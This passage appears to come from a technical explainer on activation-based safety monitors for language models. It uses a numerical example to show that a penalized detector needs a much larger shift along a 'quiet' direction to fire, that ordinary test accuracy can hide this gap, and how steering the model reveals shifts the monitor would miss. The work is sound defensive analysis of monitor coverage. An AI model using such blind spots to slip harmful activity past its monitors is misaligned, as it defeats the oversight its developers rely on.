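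In the two-direction example, suppose the monitor should catch 90% of harmful cases and flag 1% of harmless ones. For content that lies only along the quiet direction, the shift required to meet this target is about 0.037 without a penalty and about 0.60, roughly 16 times as much, with a penalty of 0.01. Both detectors could perform similarly on a test set whose harmful prompts differ from harmless ones mainly along the first direction, so ordinary accuracy figures might never reveal this difference.

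The developer can then add the same shifts while the model is running and find the smallest one that changes its behaviour. If a shift of 0.1 along the quiet direction is enough, the penalized detector misses behaviour-changing shifts between 0.1 and 0.60, while the other detector catches them. If behaviour changes only above 0.60, both detectors catch every shift in that direction that changes it.
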